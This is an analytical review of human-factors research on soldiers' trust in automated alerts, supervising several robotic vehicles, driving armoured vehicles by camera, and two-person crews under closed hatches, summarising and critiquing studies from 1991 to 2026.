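Psychologists often call acting on an alert "compliance" and relaxing without one "reliance", which is narrower than the usual sense of reliance as following whatever a system indicates. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two are separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. Some had no aid, some had a perfect alarm, and some had an alarm that was right in only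 60 per cent of trials. The faulty alarm's errors were all false alarms for one group and all missed failures for another.

As the theory predicts, an aid's misses did not make the students slower to act on its alarms. They responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds with the miss-prone aid and 0.41 seconds with the perfect one. With the false-alarm-prone aid they took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds taken by students with no aid.

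The prediction about relaxing was wrong. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge while the aid was silent. Their tracking still got worse during these periods, apparently because they kept checking the gauge, so false alarms had damaged both behaviours.

One explanation is that people notice false alarms more than misses. Another is that the noise may have been a distraction, since the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and the miss-prone aid in only 8. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), removed most of these differences. Their 60 students searched blurred images for the digit 3, with a red or green cue before each image and feedback after each answer, so both kinds of error were equally visible. When only 75 per cent of the red cues were right, students gave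 no weight to the green cues, although 90 per cent of those were right. They did take the green cues into account when 95 per cent of the red cues were right. Changing the accuracy of the green cues did not measurably change how students treated the red ones.

The clean separation is therefore wrong in one direction. Frequent false alarms from a target-finding system are likely to reduce the crew's confidence that no alert means no target. This weakens the case for a low threshold, because a crew that keeps searching everywhere gains little from the software. The strength of the effect in a vehicle is less clear, because half the trials in both experiments contained a real signal, compared with one object in 50 in the invented example. Experiments with gunners come closer to the real task.

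### Trust that fits the machine

Calibrated trust should make both misuse and disuse rarer. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See link misuse to overtrust. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene after the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

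Trust that is calibrated on average can still be wrong in particular conditions. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a system's marks are right 80 per cent of the time in desert and 20 per cent in woodland. A gunner who expects half of them to be right everywhere is correct on average but trusts the system too little in desert and too much in woodland.

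They use "specificity" for how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. In the base-rate example, the software was right 27 per cent of the time when it marked an object and 99.8 per cent of the time when it did not, so no single level of trust could suit both. Trust learned on one day also may not suit the next. A crew that trains on a range full of enemy targets learns that nearly every mark is real. The same trust is far too high on a patrol where one object in 50 is hostile, even though the software is unchanged.

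Lee and See group the sources of trust in a system into performance (how well it has worked), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A gunner who knows that the software detects heat can expect errors among warm rocks before seeing it fail there. Knowing how the software works is especially useful for anticipating misses, because a crew may never find out about an enemy that neither it nor the software noticed.

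Experience with a system does not reliably teach people how far to trust it. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, gave 41 university students 100 trials of a tracking task combined with a search for human figures in photographs. An aid announced "danger" or "safe". Nobody told the students that about 70 per cent of its alerts and 84 per cent of its all-clears were right. By the last quarter of the trials, 31 of the 41 had gone to extremes, split almost evenly between those who followed alerts without checking more than 90 per cent of the time and those who did so less than 10 per cent of the time. The average across all the students, just over half, was therefore far from what most of them did.

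Going to an extreme can be sensible, since checking takes time from the other task. But the aid and the scoring were the same for everyone, so unless the students differed greatly in skill, the two groups can't both have chosen well. An army that reported only its gunners' average reliance would miss such a split.

Selecting crews for a suspicious temperament would also be unwise. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53 per cent of the automation's failures, while the others detected 19 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

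An army could test the theory of calibration directly. If trust guides reliance, crews who learn how accurate marks and silences are in each kind of terrain should change how often they check. If their stated trust changed but their checking did not, misuse would have to have another cause, perhaps workload or orders.

### How many vehicles one soldier can supervise

A soldier who supervises robotic vehicles has to divide attention between machines as well as between marks. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), proposed a measure called fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate effectively. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, write it as

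machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring the robot back to its best performance.

In an invented case, the neglect time is 60 seconds and the interaction time is 30. The operator spends 30 seconds on vehicle A, which can then run alone for a minute. This leaves 30 seconds each for B and C before A needs help again, so the operator can manage three vehicles, but with a fourth, one would always be waiting.

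Three vehicles is an upper limit, which the operator can reach only by working without a pause. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance worsened significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Two vehicles would keep this operator busy 67 per cent of the time, so two is a more realistic number.

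The formula also assumes identical robots with unrelated tasks. In a mixed team, each robot's neglect time has to be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. If a vehicle that can run alone for only 20 seconds replaces C, the operator can no longer manage all three, even though A and B are unchanged.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested the idea with people racing to find targets in simulated mazes. Average fan-out was 1.5 for robots that stopped at any obstacle, 2.9 for robots that bounced off and 5.1 for robots that planned a route around what they could sense. With fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1. At both obstacle densities, the interaction effort calculated from the formula was about the same for all three types, as expected with identical controls. A smaller display that forced people to scroll raised the effort by 25 to 46 per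 cent, which is a risk when fitting these controls into a cramped hull.

This is indirect support, because Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time, most of which passes in the operator's head. They also found conditions in which the formula fails. When they slowed the bouncing robots so that people could run more of them, the effort per robot rose, probably because each extra robot adds to the work of monitoring and remembering what every robot was doing. Neglect times measured without a user were also too long, because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or did not trust it to get out of trouble. Distrust therefore reduces the number of vehicles a soldier can supervise, even if the vehicles are good.

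Designers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (2026) applied it to choose fleet sizes for a study of drone inspection, with measured interaction times of about 38 seconds for taking manual control and 51 seconds for planning a new path. In a simulated rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) obtained a value of 2.3 for a robot that could plan and 1.7 for one that could not. Sending one order to several machines can also raise the number, as *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) notes for military swarms. In the invented case, a single 30-second order to three vehicles takes 10 seconds per vehicle, so the formula gives seven. But if that order sends all three into a ditch, they will all need help at once.

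Average times do not show such pile-ups. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots on various handling tasks would occupy one operator for only 9 to 31 per cent of the time, but cautions that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot might wait. A laboratory robot arm can pause until someone is free, but a combat vehicle that stops in view of an anti-tank team may be destroyed while it waits.

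### The person who only watches

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting to the formula by putting it alongside interaction time:

machines per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each vehicle in the invented case waits 30 seconds for attention, the number of vehicles that one operator can supervise falls from three to two. Vehicles wait either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong.

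Their experiment put 12 people in charge of four simulated drones attacking air defences. Lapses of awareness caused much more waiting than queues did. Drones that needed help waited an average of 264 seconds while the operator was doing nothing, against 35 seconds for queuing, although the paper does not make clear whether these averages are per event or per half-hour session. Some participants forgot to fire and left a drone circling, and others let one fly into a threat area. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the type of automation.

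The most automated version armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, but even with this version the predicted capacity fell by 36 per cent. Participants did worst with an aid that recommended schedule changes, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, which makes the ranking of the versions weak evidence but casts less doubt on the size of the unnoticed delays.

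These lapses are part of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person who only watches a machine is slow to take over from it. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) attributes the problem to operators who are not engaged in the task, do not know how it is going, or do not trust the system and their fellow operators. A soldier who has been glancing at a robotic vehicle's icon on a map must notice that it has stopped and work out why before starting to steer, whereas one who has been driving it already knows where the ditch is and which way the wheels point.

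The problem undermines the usual argument for more autonomy. Suppose better software doubles the neglect time in the invented case to 120 seconds. By the original formula, one soldier could then supervise five vehicles. But if longer absences mean that the soldier needs 50 seconds to catch up and put things right, the number falls to 3.4. If each vehicle also waits 30 seconds before the soldier notices it, the number falls to 2.5. The improved vehicles would then need more supervisors than the old ones did with no waiting.

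Both ideas make predictions that soldiers could test. Fan-out predicts that performance will stop improving at a particular number of vehicles, which researchers can calculate beforehand from trials with one vehicle. *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013) presents a model in which gains shrink as vehicles are added and total output eventually falls. If output kept rising well past the calculated limit, either the formula would be wrong or the operators would be neglecting something the test did not score.

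To test for the out-of-the-loop problem, researchers could stop a vehicle at the same ditch for soldiers who had been driving it and for soldiers who had only been monitoring it, after quiet spells of different lengths. The soldiers who had been monitoring should take longer to recover, especially after a long quiet spell. Cummings and Mitchell measured unnoticed problems, not this difference in recovery time, so their result fits the prediction but does not test it directly.

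## Experiments on driving by camera instead of direct view

The hatch model requires a figure for how much of an open view cameras restore. Driving is the crew task where this is easiest to measure, because researchers can time a lap and count the barrels the driver hits.

### The barrel course of 2001

The US Army's tank engineers expected future crews to sit deep in the hull, and they asked the Army Research Laboratory how the choice of camera would affect driving. *Indirect Vision Driving With Fixed Flat Panel Displays* (Smyth, Gombash and Burcham, 2001) reports the field study that followed at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland.

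The researchers put three cameras on the roof of a HMMWV, the Army's wide four-wheeled utility truck, and three flat screens in front of the driver. Covers and canvas blocked any direct view. The screens and the frames between them filled 110 degrees of the driver's view, while the cameras covered 150, 205 or 257 degrees, depending on the lenses. For comparison, the team removed the screens and covers, and the drivers looked through the windscreen.

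The course was 590 metres of S-bends, straights and earth humps, marked by 48 pairs of barrels, with about 12 metres between pairs. The gap between the barrels in each pair was a third wider than the truck. Eight servicemen drove with each of the four views, in varying order. They practised with each view until their times and errors stopped improving, then drove the course once in each direction.

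| View | Compression ratio | Measured speed (km/h) | Speed from the formula below (km/h) | Barrels struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 22.8 | 22.3 | 3.2% |
| 150-degree cameras | 1.364 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 5.5% |
| 205-degree cameras | 1.864 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 7.2% |
| 257-degree cameras | 2.336 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 8.3% |

On average, the men drove 26.5 per cent faster with natural vision than with the cameras. Out of 96 barrels, they struck about three with direct vision and five to eight with cameras. No two views differed significantly in strikes, and Smyth and colleagues judged the differences too small to matter in practice. Their abstract gives the gap as 0.5 per cent, which does not match the rates in the body of the report. With only eight drivers, however, the test could easily have missed a real difference, and a few extra contacts per lap would matter much more if the vehicle were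 driving near soldiers on foot.

With the cab covered, the driver sat in heat and near darkness. He sat on the left of the truck but saw the view from the middle of the roof, and both eyes saw the same flat picture. The 26.5 per cent penalty reflects the combined effect of these conditions and the screens.

It may also be slightly too low. Ten men started the study, and one of them vomited and withdrew during his second trial with the screens. One of the eight in the analysis became too sick to finish his last two trials, so the researchers estimated his results from an incomplete run and his training laps. (They dropped the tenth man for reckless driving.)

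Drivers rated their workload 32 per cent higher with the cameras, mostly because the task felt more hurried and took more thought. Their SART self-ratings of demand also rose by 30 per cent, but their overall awareness scores did not change significantly, so it is unclear whether they noticed less around them.

### Scene compression

A 110-degree display has to shrink the image to show a 150-degree camera view. Smyth and colleagues calculate the compression ratio by dividing the camera's field of view by the display's, which here gives 150 / 110 = 1.364.

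Shrinking the image makes a barrel look farther away than it is and take up fewer pixels. As the truck approaches, the barrel seems to speed up and slide outwards. In a turn, the scene on the side screens rotates at a different rate from the turn the driver feels. The loss of detail was considerable. An observer reading an eye chart on the central screen scored about 20/30 with the 150-degree lenses but only 20/60 with the 257-degree ones, meaning that he had to be at 20 feet to read what a normal eye reads at 60.

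The researchers fitted a curve to the course times:

speed (km/h) = 22.31 × (compression ratio)^−0.332.

The exponent is close to minus one third, so doubling the compression cuts speed by about a fifth. For ratios of 1.364, 1.864 and 2.336, the formula gives 20.1, 18.1 and 16.8 km/h, though the report lists the last as 17.1. These three speeds average 18.4 km/h, which would make direct driving 21.5 per cent faster, compared with the 26.5 per cent the team measured.

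The formula understates the gap because it treats the windscreen as a screen with a ratio of 1. Speed fell by almost 4 km/h between the windscreen and the least compressed picture, but by less than 2 km/h more with all the further compression. This suggests that a screen slows drivers even when it hardly shrinks the scene, perhaps through blur or lost depth. Smyth and colleagues suggest instead that drivers took more care in lining up because the 150-degree picture did not show the truck's bonnet. The team did not include a run with 110-degree cameras, which would have given a true ratio of 1 on a screen.

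Smyth and colleagues also checked the formula against an earlier trial on the same site, in which drivers wore a helmet display. The display compressed a 56-degree camera view into 30 degrees, a ratio of 1.866. The formula predicts about 18 km/h for that ratio, but the drivers managed only 15.4 km/h. It fits only after a correction for the helmet's coarser picture, which raises the ratio to 3.184 and lowers the prediction to 15.2 km/h. The correction is reasonable, but one matching point is weak support for it, and the curve explains only about a third of the variation in the 2001 data.

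### Slowing down to avoid mistakes

In *Mental Workload and Task Performance for Indirect Vision Driving*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, Smyth describes drivers as setting their speed by how fast they can get the information they need. Before each gap, the driver had to find the next pair of barrels, choose an approach and line up the truck. With less detail in the picture, each step took longer, so the driver slowed until he could keep up.

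Compression may also have made the truck seem faster than it was. Smyth and colleagues calculated that 17 km/h would look like about 39 km/h through the widest lenses. They did not ask the drivers to judge their speed, however, and a later Dutch experiment found a much smaller illusion. The experimenters also helped keep errors down by coaching the drivers to approach each gap head-on and then accelerate through it.

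The camera drivers took 21 to 34 per cent longer to finish the barrel course. That delay matters little on a test course, but in combat a vehicle that took that much longer to cross open ground would give an enemy gunner more time to fire at it.

Drivers do not always slow down. *Objective Assessments of Mobility With an Early Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Prototype* (Spain and Hughes, 1991) describes trials that the US Navy ran in Hawaii in 1986 and 1987 while developing a remotely driven HMMWV. The drivers still sat in the truck, so they could feel it move. They drove with an open view, with a natural view masked to 40 by 30 degrees, or with a black-and-white helmet display with the same field of view. The display showed either one flat picture or a separate picture for each eye, from cameras on the helmet that turned with the head.

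Traffic cones marked six low-speed courses on flat asphalt. Four civilians, who had practised every course at least ten times, drove with all four views. Sixteen Marines had one practice run on each course and then drove with a single view.

The practised drivers drove more slowly with the helmet display than with a natural view but, on most courses, hit no more cones. On a tight curve they took 12.9 seconds with either natural view, 16.0 with the two-picture display and 18.4 with the flat one. The Marines drove about as fast by video as by eye, but with a natural view they hit 65 per cent fewer cones on a figure-of-eight and 50 per cent fewer on a slalom.

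Spain and Hughes suggest that a few hours of practice teach drivers to be careful when the camera picture is poor. But the practised drivers were also about twenty years older than the Marines and had more technical expertise, so practice may not be the only reason for their caution. Either way, a trial that reports only times or only errors can make a camera system look harmless.

Showing each eye a separate picture had a similar double effect. On the tight curve, the practised drivers went 13 per cent faster than with the flat picture, while the Marines hit 61 per cent fewer cones. On two other courses the Marines drove more slowly with separate pictures, possibly because they perceived depth better and could see how little room they had. The advantage was modest and did not appear in an earlier analysis that pooled the two groups.

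### Why a wider view helped navigation and hurt steering

All the drivers in the 2001 study found the 150-degree lenses best for steering and the wider ones better for finding the way. The 150-degree picture showed the barrels large and clear, but only the road just ahead. The 205-degree picture showed part of the bonnet and the road as far as the horizon, which helped drivers choose a path through the next few gaps. However, the barrels looked smaller and drivers misjudged their distance.

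These lenses changed both the width of the view and the size of objects in it. Van Erp and Padmos (2003) separated the two effects in *Image Parameters for Driving With Indirect Viewing Systems*. They tested eight Dutch military driving instructors in each experiment. In a simulator, the instructors saw either a 50-degree view at natural size, a 100-degree view at natural size on a monitor that filled a larger angle, or a 100-degree view at half size.

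At natural size, the wider view improved steering in sharp curves. Shrinking it to half size removed much of this benefit. Drivers' lateral position in the curves was 65 per cent worse, their steering was 72 per cent less steady, and their error in a lane change was six times as large. They overestimated their speed by 27 per cent at half size and 6 per cent at natural size, far less than the doubling that Smyth and colleagues' calculation would give. The harm to steering in the 2001 study therefore came from compression rather than width, and a larger display would avoid it.

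In another of van Erp and Padmos's experiments, which used a real car, drivers handled sharp curves better with the wide half-size picture than with the narrow natural-size one, whereas in the simulator they did worse. Van Erp and Padmos think that drivers in the real car could feel it swaying and so compensate for the shrunken picture. This is a reason to be cautious about results from simulators that do not move, and about applying results from inside a vehicle to remote driving.

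In Hawaii, limiting drivers' natural view to 40 by 30 degrees caused no significant loss of performance, although they made slightly more errors on every course. This seems to conflict with the Dutch finding that width matters, but the drivers in Hawaii could turn their heads into a bend. The Dutch drivers had their heads on a rest and looked through a camera fixed to the car, so the edge of the road left the picture on right-hand bends. *Effects of head-slaved and peripheral displays on lane-keeping performance and spatial orientation* supports this explanation. In its simulator experiments, drivers steered better with a 50-degree display that followed their head movements than with a fixed display of the same size.

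### Cameras against periscopes

A driver under closed hatches looks through periscopes, so a windscreen is a demanding standard for cameras to meet. The 150-degree cameras allowed 83 per cent of the direct-view speed, but how much of the speed lost by closing the hatch they recovered depends on how fast drivers could go with periscopes. If periscopes alone had allowed 75 per cent, the cameras would have recovered 8 of the 25 points lost, about a third. Researchers have to test direct view, periscopes and cameras on the same course to measure the actual share.

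Oving and van Erp (2001), in *Driving with head-slaved camera system*, tested driving by camera in an armoured vehicle. The driver wore a helmet display, and a motor on the roof turned two cameras to follow the driver's head. Direct view was always best. On paved ground, drivers controlled the vehicle better with the helmet display than with periscopes in some tasks, though the display also had drawbacks there. Off the road, they finished faster with the display than with periscopes.

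This is the most relevant comparison for a tank driver, and cameras did better in it than the glass that crews have now. But three of the seven drivers developed motion sickness on the paved section and stopped, so the off-road result comes from at most four people, all of whom could tolerate the helmet. Wide-angle lenses did not help, which fits the findings on compression.

It is less clear whether helmets or panels are better for driving. Drivers in the Army's earlier helmet trial averaged 15.4 km/h, while those with panels averaged 17.1 to 18.9 km/h. Both groups drove at about 23 km/h with direct vision. But the helmet display showed a narrower, coarser picture, and drivers lost sight of one barrel when they turned to look at the other. With a wider, sharper display, they might have driven as fast as the drivers with panels.

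### Motion sickness and delay

The inner ear senses how the head turns and which way is down, and this normally agrees with what the eyes see. The usual explanation of motion sickness is a conflict between these two senses, or between either one and what the person has learned to expect. An experienced driver may therefore suffer more from an odd camera view than a novice, because he knows better what a turn should look like.

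In the 2001 study, the average sickness score, out of a possible 120, rose from 1.2 with direct vision to 26 with cameras. Sickness was worst on sharp turns and humps. Five of the eight drivers adapted over successive runs, two grew steadily worse and one felt moderately ill throughout. Each lap took only about two minutes, while a tank driver may drive for hours. Smyth and colleagues also cite work on flight simulators in which some pilots still had symptoms more than six hours later.

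A helmet display adds its own sensory conflicts. People tilt their heads sideways in bends, by 20 degrees or more. The early Dutch camera platform could turn left and right or up and down but could not tilt, so when the driver's head tilted, the inner ear sensed it but the picture stayed level. Oving, van Erp and Schaap, in *Motion Sickness When Driving With a Head-Slaved Camera System*, tested a platform that could also tilt. Twelve people drove a car around a small circuit for about 20 minutes with each view. Their average sickness score was 17.7 without tilt, 8.4 with tilt and 2.9 with direct vision. Showing a separate picture to each eye made no measurable difference.

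Tilt was therefore a large part of the problem. The rest could have come from delay, picture quality or camera position. Camera position looks the least likely cause, because when van Erp and Padmos mounted a camera 1.7 metres behind the driver and well above him, only two of their eight drivers complained of sickness, both during their first camera run.

Delay matters more with a helmet-mounted display than with fixed panels. The picture in Oving and colleagues' system ran about 50 milliseconds late, not counting the time the motor needed to turn the cameras. If a driver turns his head at 100 degrees a second, a 50-millisecond delay leaves the scene 5 degrees behind, and the scene keeps moving for 50 milliseconds after the head stops. Fixed cameras don't follow the head, so with panels a delay shows only when the vehicle moves or turns. At 30 km/h, a delay of 100 milliseconds puts the vehicle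 83 centimetres farther along the road than the picture shows. This makes it harder to steer around an obstacle, but is probably less sickening than a scene that lags behind every head movement.

None of these experiments varied the delay, and the published limits come mostly from companies selling equipment. An article in the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, promoting equipment with a delay under 30 milliseconds, cites a British defence ministry study that set the safe limit for driving at 40 milliseconds. Saab's *How can giving armoured vehicles better situational awareness save lives* sets the limit at 80 milliseconds and advertises a delay under 50. Both limits favour the seller, because the advertised product meets them. They could still be sound, but a buyer would need to see the driving tests behind them to judge.

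### Virtual windows

By 2017 the hardware was much better. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid the aerospace company Honeywell to build a vehicle with no windows. The driver saw outside through a head-tracked display and wraparound screens. Honeywell's *Virtual And Augmented Reality Technology Now One Step Closer To The Battlefield* (2017) reports that professional drivers drove it around a rough desert course at more than 35 miles an hour (56 km/h) with a 160-degree view. The company says its design overcomes motion sickness and eye strain, but it gives no sickness scores.

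According to DARPA's *GXV-T Advances Radical Technology for Future Combat Vehicles* (2018), drivers using the system in a small all-terrain vehicle completed off-road courses in "roughly the same time" as drivers with full visibility. If so, most of the speed gap found in 2001 had closed. But DARPA did not publish the times, the number of drivers or the number of errors. The Marines in Hawaii also matched their direct-view times when driving by video, but they hit far more cones.

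In the summer of 2018, Army engineers and Honeywell installed the helmet system in a Bradley, a tracked infantry fighting vehicle whose driver sees out through periscopes when the hatch is shut. *Bradley Driving… In Stereo* (Halleaux, 2018), an Army press article, reports that pairs of forward-facing cameras fed a separate picture to each eye. The engineers wanted to compare this display with ordinary flat screens in the same vehicle, which would have removed the main weakness of the older comparison between helmets and panels.

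By October the prototype had passed tests at Camp Grayling in Michigan, and user tests were due at Fort Stewart in Georgia, according to Electronics360's *Honeywell Testing Virtual Window Technology For U.S. Army's Bradley Fighting Vehicle* (2018). Neither article gives speeds, errors or sickness scores, so the tests show that the system could be fitted to a Bradley and used to drive it, but not how well it compares with periscopes or panels. Honeywell kept developing the system, and Defense Advancement's *The Honeywell 360 Display Headset* (2024) describes a promotional video of a man using it to drive a blacked-out Hummer.

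Another DARPA project addressed the conflict between steering and route choice. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote software that worked out a safe, fast route and drew it over the driver's picture. DARPA reports that drivers travelled faster between waypoints and almost never paused to decide where to go. A driver with this aid may not need a compressed wide view to plan a path, but must still judge when to doubt the software's route.

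### What better screens can and cannot fix

Some of the trouble in 2001 came from the screens, which had only 640 by 480 pixels. The picture smeared in fast turns and over humps. One driver lost sight of barrels in the 12-centimetre gap between panels, and a dark shadow across the road could look like a solid block. Newer cameras and displays should remove most of the smear and sharpen the detail. Van Erp and Padmos found that steering suffered mainly when the picture refreshed fewer than five times a second, which is very slow by current standards.

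A display compresses the scene whenever the camera covers a wider angle than the display fills in the driver's view. Higher resolution reduces only part of the effect, and people still misjudge distance and speed. Larger panels would help, but a cramped hull has little room for them. A helmet display avoids the compression by showing a small part of the scene at natural size and letting the driver look around, which is the best argument for using one. However, the system has to follow every head movement, including tilt, with very little delay. How much delay people can tolerate depends on the inner ear.

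Drivers under armour also lose outside sound, which no display restores. *Impact of External Audio on Driving Task Performance* (2025) reports a test in which people steered a simulated military vehicle through a slalom while watching for threats from the air. They drove better when they could hear sound from outside. This is one of the few recent measured results on driving under armour, as most published figures on helmet displays, panel displays and stereo images are more than twenty years old.

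All of these experiments used small groups, from seven drivers in the armoured vehicle to twenty in Hawaii. Groups of this size are large enough to detect a 26 per cent loss of speed but too small to detect a modest rise in accidents. The courses were short and marked out in advance, and most were flat. Nobody was shooting, and few drivers had any task besides driving. Most importantly, most of the drivers could slow down when the picture was poor. A driver under fire may have to keep going at full speed, and a poor picture would then probably cause steering errors instead, as it did when van Erp and Padmos fixed the car's speed and when the Marines chose not to slow down.

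## Simulator experiments on small crews behind closed hatches

Most drivers in the camera experiments only had to steer. A crew under an unmanned turret would also have to search, shoot, talk on the radio and perhaps lead other vehicles, with fewer people to share the work. *Future Combat Vehicle (FCV)* (Minkov, Brickner and colleagues, 2013) describes two simulator experiments with such a crew at the Israeli army's battle laboratory.

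### Two people and five screens

The proposed vehicle had a crew of two, a commander and a "warrior", who sat side by side at the front of the hull with the hatches shut. Each had five large screens, which covered 30 degrees each and 150 degrees in total. Both saw the same 90 degrees in the middle, and each saw another 60 degrees on their own side, so together they could watch 210 degrees at once. To look elsewhere, they turned the picture in steps of 90 degrees.

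Software marked possible targets and threats in their true positions on the panorama, but the crew had to identify them. Touching a mark turned the gun sight towards it. Each person also had screens for the sight, the map and the vehicle's systems, and one set of hand controls for driving and shooting. Either person could do any job, and the commander could reassign the work at any time.

For comparison, the laboratory used an existing simulator of a four-person tank. Eight experienced tank soldiers took part as four pairs, two pairs in each experiment. Over five working days, each pair trained for two days and then fought equivalent missions in both simulators, in towns, villages and open country. One pair used the new vehicle while the other used the tank, and then they swapped, so that practice would not favour either machine.

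A pair fills only two of a tank's four seats. Minkov and colleagues do not say who sat in the other two, or whether software did that work. The old tank would be harder to match with a skilled human gunner and loader than with two stand-ins following a script. They also do not say whether the tank's commander could look out of a simulated open hatch.

### One vehicle alone

In Experiment I, each vehicle fought by itself. Minkov and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the two-person vehicle and the tank. This is weak evidence that the two performed equally well, because with only two pairs in the experiment, even a large difference could have failed to reach significance. The researchers withheld the detailed figures for security reasons, so readers cannot tell whether the results were close or too variable to separate.

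Crews in both vehicles relied on automatic detection, so the experiment does not show how well two people would search if the software missed things. Minkov and colleagues also acknowledge that the simulated detection was more reliable than real equipment at the time.

Problems with the view caused the clearest failures in the new vehicle. The vehicle's own structure hid the ground close by, so crews misjudged distances and hit obstacles, especially in towns. They also misread slopes and rolled the vehicle over. The simulator may have made rollovers more likely, because a driver in a real vehicle would feel the hull begin to tilt.

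In both vehicles, crews also sometimes could not find an object in the outside view that they had seen on the map. They lost track when more than two things happened at once, and colleagues had to repeat radio messages to them. The researchers judged awareness from how well crews performed and from the opinion of a senior officer or other expert who watched them, rather than using SAGAT or SART. Their findings on awareness are therefore not independent of their findings on performance.

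By default, the commander handled the radio and the targets while the warrior drove, navigated and helped identify what the software had marked. Some commanders instead gave the warrior the nearby targets and kept the distant ones. Some pairs let whoever noticed a target deal with it. Minkov and colleagues compare this to how helicopter crews work, and conclude that the warrior needs nearly all of a commander's skills except command itself. A two-person crew therefore needs fewer people but more training for at least one of them.

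The laboratory then changed the displays to include a top-down view of the vehicle and its immediate surroundings, and an indicator that warned the crew when the vehicle was close to tipping over. In Experiment II the top-down view prevented collisions and the rollovers stopped. This is good evidence that both problems came from missing information rather than from having too few people. But the simulator had the exact position of every wall and ditch, whereas a real vehicle would have to detect them with its sensors.

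### Leading a second tank

Tanks seldom fight alone, so in Experiment II the commander also led a platoon of two vehicles. Because the laboratory had only one simulator of each kind, the platoon was always one new vehicle and one old tank. The commander led it from each in turn.

Commanders destroyed an average of 43 per cent of the targets when they led from the old tank and 27 per cent when they led from the new vehicle. The expert observer noticed that commanders in the new vehicle could not attend to their own vehicle and the platoon at the same time, so they neglected one or the other.

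The gap is large, but it comes from two pairs of soldiers, and Minkov and colleagues report neither a significance test nor each pair's results. They also do not make clear whether the percentages include targets that the second vehicle destroyed. The gap was probably widened because the soldiers already knew how to fight a conventional tank and had only two days to learn the new vehicle, though perfect top-down pictures and reliable target detection probably narrowed it.

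### View, crew or command

The new vehicle differed from the tank in its view, controls and crew size, and Experiment II added the task of command. The camera view alone probably did not cause the 16-point gap, because crews rated the outside picture excellent and the gap appeared after the laboratory had fixed the two worst faults in the view. Cameras might still make it harder to keep track of a second tank, but neither experiment tested this separately.

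Leading a platoon cannot alone explain the gap either, because the commander of the old tank had the same platoon to lead. Doing so may have hurt that crew's performance too, but the researchers withheld the share of targets it destroyed without a platoon to lead, which is needed to check.

The harm most plausibly came from the combination of command duties and a small crew. In a hypothetical example, running their own vehicle takes up 25 per cent of a commander's time with a crew of four and 60 per cent with a crew of two. Both commanders can cope with this workload. Leading a platoon takes another 40 per cent, which brings the totals to 65 and 100 per cent. Only the commander of the two-person crew then exceeds the 70 per cent limit that Cummings and Mitchell reported. On these figures, crew size would make no difference in a single-vehicle test but a large difference in a platoon test.

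This account fits what the observer saw, but another experiment could test it directly by having crews of two, three and four lead the same platoon from the hull, using the same cameras and software. If four people behind screens did as well as four in the old tank, the cause of the poor results would be the missing crew members. If they still destroyed only about 27 per cent of the targets, the cause would be the view or the controls. Minkov and colleagues suggested either more automation or a third person for command vehicles, and proposed testing a three-person station.

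Short missions also leave out much of what a crew does. Creed (2018), in *Why Tanks Need 4 Crew Members, Not 3*, argues from experience as a US Army tank officer that a crew needs four people to guard and maintain the tank and still get enough rest. If one person has to stay awake through an eight-hour night, the members of a four-person crew can each sleep for six hours, but those of a two-person crew can each sleep for only four. Experiments in which soldiers leave the simulator at the end of the working day cannot show how a two-person crew would fight after a week.

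### Commanders given screens in the 1990s

In American simulations from two decades earlier, every crew had the same number of people and only the commanders' equipment differed, so the effect of the equipment can be separated from that of crew size. Leibrecht, Meade and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluation of the Combat Vehicle Command and Control System*, compared six tank battalions that used radio and paper maps with six that also had digital equipment. Commanders with the digital equipment could see the positions of friendly vehicles on a map screen and use it to send and receive written reports. They also had a thermal viewer that turned independently of the gun, so commander and gunner could search in different directions.

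Each battalion consisted of eight real crews at Fort Knox, Kentucky, and many computer-controlled vehicles. The battalion commander, the operations officer, three company commanders and their three deputies each had a gunner and a driver. A simulated automatic loader replaced the fourth crew member. After three days of training, each battalion was to fight a delaying battle, a counterattack and a second delaying battle.

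The new equipment helped crews find targets. Company commanders and their deputies who used it took an average of 1.8 to 2.1 minutes, depending on the battle, to measure the range to an enemy vehicle after it came into view. Those with conventional equipment took 2.4 to 2.9 minutes. In the second delaying battle, the farthest target they ranged was on average 2,775 metres away with the new equipment and 2,342 metres away without it.

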